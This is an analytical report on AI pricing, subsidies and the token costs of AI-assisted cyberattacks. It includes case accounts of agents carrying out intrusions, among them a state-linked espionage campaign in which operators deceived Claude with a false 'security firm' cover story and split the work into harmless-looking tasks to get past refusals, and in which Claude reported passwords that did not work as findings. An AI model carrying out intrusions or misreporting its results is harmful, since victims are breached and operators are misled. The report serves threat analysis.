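# Cheap access to frontier AI models and AI-assisted cyberattacks: what higher prices or a provider's failure would change

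## How attackers use AI models, and the argument from cheap access

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an intrusion, theft or extortion in which an AI model does a substantial part of the technical work. At first, criminals and spies used AI models mainly for advice and help with writing. Models can now operate software by themselves, and some attackers have them carry out whole stages of an operation. These attacks can be very cheap. In a campaign that began in September 2026, AI models broke into about 100 companies for roughly $50 each, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026).

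Prices like that have led some people to argue that the threat comes from AI companies selling access to their best models for less than it costs to supply. On this view, if the companies raised their prices, or if one of them went bankrupt, attackers would lose a cheap tool and the number of attacks would fall.

### Models, agents and tokens

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces new text in response to what a user sends it. The most capable models are called frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. These models run on computers that the company or its partners control, so the company can watch the traffic, set the price and cut a customer off. Other developers release open-weight models. They publish the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model, and no one can withdraw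 it afterward.

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a scan. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The loop can run for hours without a person stepping in. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, works this way, and attackers like it for the same reasons programmers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them had misused Claude Code.

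Providers measure usage in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one, and usually charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. The security vendor Pensar cites $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic opened to selected partners in April 2026. Agents are expensive because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has read about 20 million tokens in total. At Mythos Preview's price for reading, that costs $500 before any discount for repeated text.

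People get access in four ways, and a price rise would affect each of them differently.

- A free tier or trial costs nothing but limits usage. Underground sellers exploit such promotional offers and resell the access at a fraction of the official price, as Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes.
- A flat subscription charges a fixed monthly fee. The investment firm Forgepoint Capital points out that the same $20 seat can cover 15 minutes of code completion or a ten-hour job by an agent, so heavy users get far more computing for their money than light ones.
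- A metered programming interface, or API, bills for each token. The bill grows with the work.
- With an open-weight model, the user pays for hardware and electricity, or rents a machine, and pays no fee per token to a developer.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because running open models themselves takes expertise and computing resources.

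### What models do at each stage of an intrusion

An intrusion is a chain of steps, and models do not contribute equally to all of them.

Attackers start by finding targets. Models are good at this because much of the work is collecting public information about an organisation, its staff and its exposed systems. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Microsoft has observed North Korean groups using models to profile high-value targets and study published software flaws. Models also write the deceptive emails that attackers use to gain access. Microsoft found that recipients were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated ones.

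The attacker's next step is to find a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* explains that these flaws tend to be in the obscure components that process incoming data, rather than in obvious security code such as password storage. Researchers find them by following the data through those components. Few experts would bother to learn such code, and this "scarcity of elite attention", as the essay calls it, used to protect a lot of software. That protection is weakening because a model can read obscure code cheaply. Many intruders skip this step, though, and log in with a stolen or leaked password.

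An attacker who knows of a flaw still needs an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to gain access. Of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's records, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop malware or other tools, the most common use. Frontier models are much more capable than the ones most of those people had. CSIS reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 72.4% of the time in testing.

Once inside, the attacker has to move through the network, from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable. Only 54 of the banned accounts (6.5%) used a model for this, though Guru and colleagues found usage shifting towards it. Between the first and second halves of their year, tool-building fell by 12% while searching for accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, tests how well models can move through a network on cyber ranges, simulated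 networks that experts build for the purpose. In its spring 2026 evaluation, Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) fairly objects that the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders, but real attackers have since carried out serious attacks with weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an extortion crew that used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

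In the last stage, attackers make money by selling the data, extorting the victim or reselling the access. They use models here too, with mixed results. In a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026, an agent negotiated with the victim. But Walton told Axios that the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack had not encrypted the data in a way that would let the victim recover it.

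Any argument about price has to account for the whole chain of steps in an attack. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that automating one step may simply shift the bottleneck to another, such as hiring skilled staff or finding new victims. By the same logic, higher token prices should reduce the number of attacks only where the model's work makes up a large part of an attack's cost or limits how fast attackers can work.

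### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. Over ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified the affected organisations. They attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Anthropic disclosed it publicly in November.

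The group had picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks, none of which looked malicious alone. They told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, gathered passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary of the report.

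Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check everything. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools. Guru and colleagues later gave it the maximum score of 100 on their risk scale, although it used only 30 distinct techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in how it used an agent to chain techniques together. The group seems to have gained skilled labour from the model more than secret knowledge, and labour is an input whose price ought to matter.

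It is unclear whether the price mattered to this group. Anthropic did not publish what the operators paid, and a well-funded state service could probably have paid much more. Anthropic is also the main source for the episode, and it could see only what happened on its own service.

In the spring of 2026, CSIS still regarded the campaign as an exception and considered autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". By September, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic acknowledges that it hand-picked these cases, so they establish that small actors can now work this way but give little indication of how many do.

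### Why defenders need the same capability

The operators' cover story was believable because security researchers do ask for these things. A researcher who wants to fix a program reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and writes a test that makes it fail. Often the researcher then builds a working exploit, since that is the most convincing proof that a flaw is serious. An attacker takes the same steps, then uses the flaw instead of reporting it.

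Much of the benefit so far has gone to the people who report software flaws. Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports the first results of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Within six weeks, researchers and partners had found 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, 6,202 of them confirmed or suspected to be of high or critical severity. ISRG, an internet security non-profit, says that AI-written flaw reports were quite likely to be worthless in 2025 but probably describe real bugs in 2026.

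A provider cannot easily sell this capability only to defenders. Forlini reports that when an AI agent attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's defenders asked a closed model for help, but it refused. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A general price rise is even less selective than a refusal, because it applies to attackers and defenders alike.

### The argument, premise by premise

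Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, has circulated a compact version of the argument on X. He relayed a remark by a former Anthropic employee that hackers prefer the "massively subsidized" subscriptions of the AI labs to open models. Spelled out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. AI companies sell access to frontier models below cost.
2. Attackers depend on that access and pay its price.
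3. Attackers would attack less if access cost more.
4. No substitute is good enough to take its place.

Therefore higher prices, or the failure of a provider, would shrink the threat.

The claim that AI firms subsidize access is widespread but hard to assess. Users in the FreeBSD forum thread *AI finds thousands of zero-day exploits... including in FreeBSD* assume that AI firms underprice tokens to win market share and will have to stop when investors want profits. One of them adds that nobody can currently say what a token really costs. The answer depends largely on what "cost" includes, since a price can cover the computing for one more request but fall short once training and overheads are included.

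Premise 2 contains one claim about dependence and another about payment, and either could be false without the other. On dependence, MalwareTech argues that most criminals do not use generative AI because they can buy ready-made criminal services that are cheaper and work better. On payment, some of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen credentials, so someone else was billed.

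In the essay *Risk Tokens*, the investor mhdempsey notes that getting a model to ignore its safety rules often takes 50 to 500 attempts, which cost a few dollars in total. The essay proposes deterring misuse by charging exponentially more for each risky request, so that the same attempts could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. This scheme raises the price of suspicious requests alone, while the argument from cheap access needs an ordinary price rise for everyone to have a similar effect.

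In the exchange on X, someone replied to the former employee that open models are already capable enough to substitute for closed ones. According to AISI's measurements, the best open models are some months behind the closed frontier, so whether they are an adequate substitute may depend on how long an attacker is willing to wait.

The conclusion also covers two events, a price rise and a provider's failure, that need different premises. Higher prices would deter attackers whether or not today's prices are below cost, so the subsidy matters only as a reason to expect prices to rise. If a provider shut down, attackers would lose access through it no matter what they were willing to pay, and stolen credentials would stop working along with paid ones.

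Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attacks rely on closed frontier models, half of those attackers pay for access, half of the payers would give it up at the higher price, and half of those would find no adequate substitute. The price rise would then prevent one attack in sixteen, about 6%, even though each condition holds in half of the cases. If all the closed providers shut down at once, attackers would lose access whether or not they paid, so the shutdown would prevent one attack in four. The failure of a single provider would prevent far fewer, because attackers could also switch to its rivals' models.

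Defenders buy AI access from the same companies as attackers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays Drew Breunig's observation that securing a system may require spending more tokens on finding its flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. If so, a price rise affects both sides, and the outcome depends on which side cuts back more. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* argues that cheap computing helps attackers more, since they can pay for many attempts and need only one to work. Yet it also cites Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, who warned in 2025 that the growing cost of frontier AI could make it unaffordable for defenders.

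Fewer attacks would not necessarily mean fewer breaches. If 1,000 attacks succeed 8% of the time, there are 80 breaches. If higher token prices cut the number of attacks to 900 but also leave enough flaws unfixed to raise the success rate to 9%, there are 81.

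## Whether access to frontier models is sold below cost

The argument's first premise, that AI companies sell access to frontier models below cost, is probably false for the metered API. Anthropic's API customers seem to pay roughly six times what the computing costs. The premise is true for heavy users on flat subscriptions and for free tiers. Whether prices also cover training depends on the company. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic came close to breaking even, while OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

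### Four meanings of "subsidised"

People who call AI access subsidised can mean any of four things.

- The price of a request may be lower than the cost of the computing that answers it. The company then loses money on every sale.
- The price may cover that computing but leave too little for training new models, paying staff and other overheads. The company then loses money as a whole.
- Light users may pay for heavy ones, as they do on flat subscriptions.
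- The company may give access away through free tiers, trials and credits, and recover the cost from investors, advertisers or paying customers.

An AI company can lose money overall while making money on each request, though news stories often treat a company-wide loss as a loss on each request. Suppose a company charges $10 for a job that needs $3 of computing, and sells 1,000 of these jobs. It has $7,000 left after paying for the computing. If it also spends $8,000 on training its next model and $2,000 on salaries, it loses $3,000 overall. But each job earned $7, so turning customers away would have made the loss bigger, and selling 1,500 jobs at the same price would have produced a $500 profit. If the company charged $2 per job instead, it would lose $1 on each one, so selling more would increase its loss.

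### What it costs to answer a request

The best evidence on computing costs is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale in November 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that computing went into research and development, and less than a third served customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The computing used to serve customers therefore cost under $3 billion, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

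SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, similarly estimated Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and at that margin it costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Both estimates rely on the same filing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

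The margin on some sales may also be thinner. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them. According to Evans (2026), in *31 June 2026*, Anthropic counts revenue before deducting such payments, whereas OpenAI counts it after. Some of the apparent margin may therefore go to the cloud companies.

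Anthropic also leaves out the number of tokens it processed and its revenue and cost per token. A product could lose money despite the 85% average, but the possible loss is limited. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, reports that usage-based sales brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%. If all the serving cost came from usage-based customers, they would still have paid about five times what their computing cost. If it all came from subscribers, their computing would have used up 71% of their fees. On these figures, even subscriptions cover their computing costs as a group.

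The cost of one more request also changes with demand. PitchBook (2026) explains that a model processes a prompt in one parallel pass but writes its response one token at a time, and each token requires reading the entire model from memory again. Providers therefore batch requests so that one read serves many customers, which makes the cost per request much lower on a busy machine than on a half-empty one.

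When a provider's machines are at capacity, serving another request costs as much as renting the extra computing for it. Anthropic faced this in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, as Strauss and O'Reilly describe, and its computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. At such times an extra request costs more than the average one, but it would have to cost more than six times the average to wipe out an 85% margin.

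OpenAI's gross margin is lower, at 42% for 2025 and 39% for the first quarter of 2026, according to 张 (2026), *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The SemiAnalysis analysts attribute some of the gap to the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, so the margin on a paid request is probably well above 39%.

API access is most likely to be sold below computing cost when a model's price has just dropped sharply. In late July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. PitchBook notes that a price cut reduces gross margin unless better hardware or higher machine utilization offsets it. For example, if Luna used to sell for $1.00 and needed 25 cents of computing, the new price of 20 cents would be below cost, unless OpenAI had also reduced the computing cost to less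 than 20 cents. Outsiders cannot tell whether Luna's new price covers its computing cost.

### Training and the rest of the bill

Until recently, AI companies sold below full cost. In early 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, including training (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). In the last quarter of that year, it earned 67 cents (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That rose to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

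Most of Anthropic's $104 billion headline loss for the first nine months of 2026 comes from an accounting charge, not from subsidizing customers. The $94.3 billion charge is on convertible notes and similar contracts that will turn into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets the charge aside and calls the company profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

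The operating result is more useful for judging prices. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.7 billion in the first quarter, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it also booked a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Over the nine months it lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, so its prices came within about 4% of covering all its operating costs.

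Most training belongs in the cost of staying in business, because a company that stopped training would soon have little to sell at today's prices. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. The objection that training is an investment, and that charging all of it to today's customers overstates the cost of serving them, would be more convincing if models lasted longer.

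Future bills are much larger. Sacra counts about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. These are promises to pay later, so they do not show that today's prices are too low. They also do not clearly push prices up. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. An airline with empty seats usually cuts fares. (Whether the commitments could sink the company is a matter for the later section on provider failure.)

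OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost about $21 billion from operations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The audited accounts behind such figures first appeared in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Research spending accounts for most of the gap. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI made a gross profit of $2.2 billion and spent $8.6 billion on research and development, according to 张.

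OpenAI's finances had improved a little by the third quarter, when it took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Customers paid for slightly less than half of its spending, and investors paid for the rest. Like the company in the example above, OpenAI makes a profit on the average sale but spends several times that profit on research.

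### The $200 subscription worth $14,000

The most widely repeated evidence of a subsidy is about subscriptions. In June 2026 several technology sites reported that a $200 ChatGPT plan could yield up to $14,000 of use a month at API prices (for example, Morales, 2026, *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*). The figure comes from SemiAnalysis. According to Cuofano (2026), in *The Subsidized AGI Economy*, SemiAnalysis bought one of each OpenAI and Anthropic plan, ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits, then calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. Anthropic's $200 plan came to about $8,000, compared with the previous rule of thumb of $2,000.

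Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* puts the most extreme case at $14,000 of use a month on a $200 subscription, or 70 times the fee. That figure values the use at OpenAI's API list price, which may include a large profit. SemiAnalysis itself assumed a 75% margin on the API when it modelled what the plans cost to supply. On that assumption, the computing would cost $3,500, or 17.5 times the fee, and OpenAI would lose $3,300 a month on the subscriber. That is still a big subsidy, but a quarter of what the list price suggests. If the true margin is higher, the subsidy is smaller.

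The API list price is the right measure of what a subscriber's usage costs a provider only when the provider has no spare computing capacity. Each token the subscriber uses is then one the provider could have sold through the API. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so the list price may sometimes be the right measure.

Few people use a plan to its limit, and TechSpot rightly describes the $14,000 as a theoretical maximum. At a 75% margin, OpenAI breaks even on a subscriber who uses 5.7% of the $200 plan's allowance, and Anthropic breaks even at 10%. The break-even point for other plans in the test was as high as 20%.

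So a plan's profitability depends on the mix of its users. If 97 of 100 people on the $200 ChatGPT plan use 2% of their allowance and the other three use all of it, OpenAI spends $17,290 on computing and collects $20,000 in fees. With five heavy users instead of three, it spends $24,150 and loses money on the group. Profitability is also hard to predict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, picked the plan's price himself and expected a profit, but in January 2025 he said that OpenAI was losing money on it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

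hamy.xyz's *How Much OpenCode + GPT 5.6 Usage Do You Get* describes one programmer's heavy but ordinary use of OpenAI's $100-a-month plan. Three days of work used 75% of the weekly quota. The 407 million tokens would have cost $413 through the API. At that rate, using the full quota every week would come to about $2,200 a month at API prices, or 22 times the fee. About 90% of the input was cached, meaning that the model had already processed the same text and OpenAI charged a lower rate for it. With less repetition, the same number of tokens would have cost much more through the API. This is one person's account, as the programmer acknowledges, but it suggests that the SemiAnalysis ceiling is in a realistic range.

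This subsidy matters most for the argument about attackers. The former Anthropic employee whose remark Masad relayed was talking about subscriptions, and an attacker who runs agents for hours during an intrusion uses far more of a plan's allowance than the average subscriber does. An attacker who pays for a subscription and uses it fully gets computing below cost, funded mainly by subscribers who use much less.

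### Free access and hosted open-weight models

Free tiers are below cost regardless of a provider's overall finances, though advertising is starting to pay for some of the use. OpenAI began showing ads on ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the ad business was on track to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors and paying customers still fund most of the free use. Companies also subsidize security researchers specifically by giving them credits.

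Hosted open-weight models are priced differently because many companies can sell the same model, so a host that charges much more than its computing costs will lose customers to a cheaper one. Several American companies, including Fireworks, sell access to Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Because of this competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, expect hosts to charge little more than their hardware costs.

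The host did not have to pay for training, though, because the developer paid for it and then released the model for free. A host can therefore sell access to an open-weight model indefinitely for less than its full cost, including training, without losing money on any request. Some hosts have temporarily charged nothing. Gundlach and colleagues found prices of zero in their data and removed them, since promotional prices do not reflect costs.

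### List prices and their trend

Recent list prices at the two largest closed providers match almost exactly. The Claude prices below come from Sacra and the GPT prices from OpenAI.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
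| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |

An agent's bill depends heavily on the discount for cached text, which OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price to read. The 200-step agent in the previous section read about 20 million tokens. Reading them with GPT-6 Astra would cost $200 at the full rate, but $38 if 90% of the text was cached.

Prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, a restricted successor to Mythos Preview, and costs 60% less per token than Mythos Preview did in April. *The Price of Progress* measures the trend more carefully. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT collected price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a standard test. The cost of the whole test is a better measure than the price per token because newer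 models often write far more tokens before they answer.

They then fitted an equation for each test:

log(cost of test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score *s*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. The number of interest, β₂, is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost for models with the same score. A β₂ of −1.6 would mean that the cost falls to about a fifth of its previous level each year, since *e*^−1.6 is about 0.2. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a sensible buyer would choose among those.

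The cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain because it is based on 19 models. Across all models, including those that were poor value, prices fell only about half as fast. The fall was steepest for the most capable models. On the science test, GPQA-Diamond, the cost of a score in the top range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for a score in the lowest range.

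Yet the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once because matching last year's ability can get cheaper while the newest top model uses far more tokens per task. Suppose this year's best model costs $10 per million tokens and needs a million tokens for a task, for a total of $10. Next year, a cheaper model does the task equally well for $1 or $2. The new best model costs only $5 per million tokens but uses 10 million tokens to reason through the task, for a total of $50. On GPQA-Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

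The study also offers some evidence that closed models were not being sold below computing cost. To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They found that better algorithms lowered prices by a factor of about 3 a year. Prices of closed models fell slightly faster than those of open ones. They take this as a sign that competition was reducing profit margins, which companies already selling below computing cost would not have had.

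### Tighter limits and metered billing

Providers have begun to shrink the subsidy to heavy subscribers, mostly without raising subscription prices. When customers exceed their ChatGPT plan's allowance, OpenAI now charges them by the token instead of by the message, at the same rates across its products. It also reopened its $200 plan to new customers with a lower allowance, a reduction it attributes to the growing efficiency of its models. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations costs $20 a month per seat, plus all usage at API rates.

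Some of the changes gave customers more for their money. When OpenAI introduced a $500 plan, it also raised the allowance for its coding agent on the $100 plan, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Competition for customers is still strong enough to offset some of the pressure to charge more.

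### How far prices would rise

Suppose each kind of subsidy ended, and customers bought as much as before.

If providers stopped selling below computing cost, API prices would barely change, because most are already well above that cost. Only a few heavily discounted models might become more expensive. Prices for hosted open-weight models would stay about the same, except for promotional offers.

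To cover its full costs from revenue, Anthropic would need to charge about 4% more than it did in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI would need to roughly double its prices, based on its third-quarter results. It could hardly do that alone, because Anthropic currently sells comparable models at the same list prices. Growing faster or spending less on research would be easier, and OpenAI expects to break even in 2029 or 2030.

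Heavy subscribers would face the largest increase. A person who uses the whole allowance of the $200 ChatGPT plan would pay $3,500 a month if OpenAI charged only for the computing, and $14,000 at the API prices of June 2026. Even a subscriber on whom OpenAI now breaks even would pay $800 at those prices. Free users would pay $20 a month for an ordinary plan, or a few cents for a short request through the API.

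None of these increases would last long for a buyer who needs only a fixed level of ability. If costs keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, they would offset a doubling of prices within four to five months. If better algorithms were the only source of savings, that would take less than eight months. Even the jump from $200 to $14,000 would last only roughly two to two and a half years.

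## What an AI-assisted attack costs in tokens

In most AI-assisted attacks with known costs, the tokens cost very little. In the best-documented campaign of 2026, the bill came to roughly $4 per website the agents tried and $50 per website they broke into. In a December 2026 test, a frontier model took over a well-protected simulated company network for a median of $168. Costs reach tens of thousands of dollars when a model has to discover something new, such as an unknown flaw in code that experts have studied for years.

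### What a cost figure includes

Published figures range from about a dollar to $100,000, partly because they measure different things. The cost per attempt is the token bill for one try at one target, whether or not it works. The cost per successful breach is the bill for the whole campaign, failures included, divided by the number of targets breached. It follows from the average cost of an attempt and the share of attempts that succeed:

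cost per breach = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attacker who spends $5 on each of 100 websites and breaks into four of them pays $125 per breach. Counting only the four successful runs would put the cost at $5. Most of the money goes on failures, so the cost per breach depends heavily on how early an agent stops working on a hopeless target. If each of the 96 failures cost $1 instead of $5, the cost per breach would fall to $29.

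The cost per flaw found covers only the search for mistakes in a program, and the cost of a single successful run can be misleading. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But Anthropic paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, and could not have known in advance which one would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in total, the average cost was about $500 per finding.

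The cost given for a working exploit usually excludes the cost of finding the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in Linux into full control of a machine for less than $2,000 each. An attacker can use the same exploit many times, so a $2,000 exploit that works on 200 machines adds $10 to the cost of each breach.

All four figures cover only what the attacker spends on the model. The attacker also has to choose targets, rent servers, check the agents' work and turn access into money. That last step is quick for a thief who drains a smart contract (a program that holds cryptocurrency), but an intruder on a shop's website still has to collect card numbers and find a buyer.

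### The campaign against online shops

Forlini's account of the $50 breaches comes from an investigation by Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. In September 2026 another company, Gambit Security, recovered a server that criminals had used against online marketplaces and found several AI hacking tools on it, including Cairn, a free program that coordinates teams of agents. Such tools often have a web-based control panel, and some operators forget to set a password for it. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes how NorForge searched the internet for open panels and found more than 20 that probably belonged to criminals.

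Cairn treats each target as a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents post every fact they discover to a shared board, choose what to try next, and add the result. A human can also post hints there. Anyone who opened an unprotected panel could read the whole board, so Fagerland could watch the attacks as they happened.

Fourteen of the panels, with more than 1,100 projects between them, belonged to one Chinese-language operation. A Reuters story, published in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), attributes the campaign to a single hacker. NorForge refers to a group, and the panels may not show which is correct.

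The campaign began on September 25 and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The operator seems to have automated the choice of targets. One typical task included a list of shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million and a note that an automated browser had already confirmed they accepted orders. The operator described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later.

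By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100, including those of the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported finding a subtle mistake in how the panel processed data and using it to run their own commands on the server.

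How much damage the campaign did is less clear. Claims Journal notes that Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took, if any. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site was standalone and held only product support information. A breach like that may be worth nothing to a criminal.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign, which appeared to use a mixture of Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, consumed about $5,000 worth of tokens. The other figures follow by division:

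- $5,000 ÷ 1,200 sites tried ≈ $4 per attempt
- 100 breaches ÷ 1,200 sites tried ≈ 8% success
- $5,000 ÷ 100 breaches = $50 per breach

NorForge's own calculation used rounder numbers, about $5 per project and a 10% success rate, and also gave $50 per successful project. But Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) notes that NorForge had no access to the agents' actual token use and acknowledged considerable uncertainty. Operators also judged project success by different criteria.

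The $4 average looks low if Claude did much of the work. For the 200-step agent in the first section, reading alone would cost about $15 at Claude Opus 5.5's list price, even with 90% of the text cached. The $4 average is more plausible if a cheap DeepSeek model did most of the reading, or if many projects ended early. If every attempt had cost $15, the campaign would have cost about $18,000, or $180 per breach.

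Forty hours of the operator's time at $25 an hour would add $1,000, or $10 per breach. If only one breach in four gave access worth selling, each useful breach would cost $200 in tokens on Fagerland's estimate. Still, the average breach would cost $1,000 in tokens only if his estimate were 20 times too low.

Costs this low make smaller organisations worth attacking. Two smaller businesses were among the victims that confirmed a breach to Reuters. *Offense at Scale*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, argues that many security programmes assume skilled attackers are scarce and therefore selective.

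### What controlled tests measure

In a controlled test, researchers know exactly how many tokens the model used. The drawback is that they built or chose the target themselves and usually know it can be breached.

Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz tested agents on web-hacking challenges modelled on real flaws, at a cost of less than $50 per challenge. The agents did better when the researchers gave them a particular target than when they had to work out where to look. The shop campaign's agents had a specific site to attack, but no guarantee that it contained a flaw they could use.

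Quantro's July 2026 study found a much lower figure, a median of $2.83 per proof of concept. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates a flaw. It may only crash the program, while an attacker usually needs to control it. A median also gives little information about the difficult cases. If nine proofs of concept cost $2.83 each and a tenth cost $300, the median would still be $2.83, but the average would be about $33.

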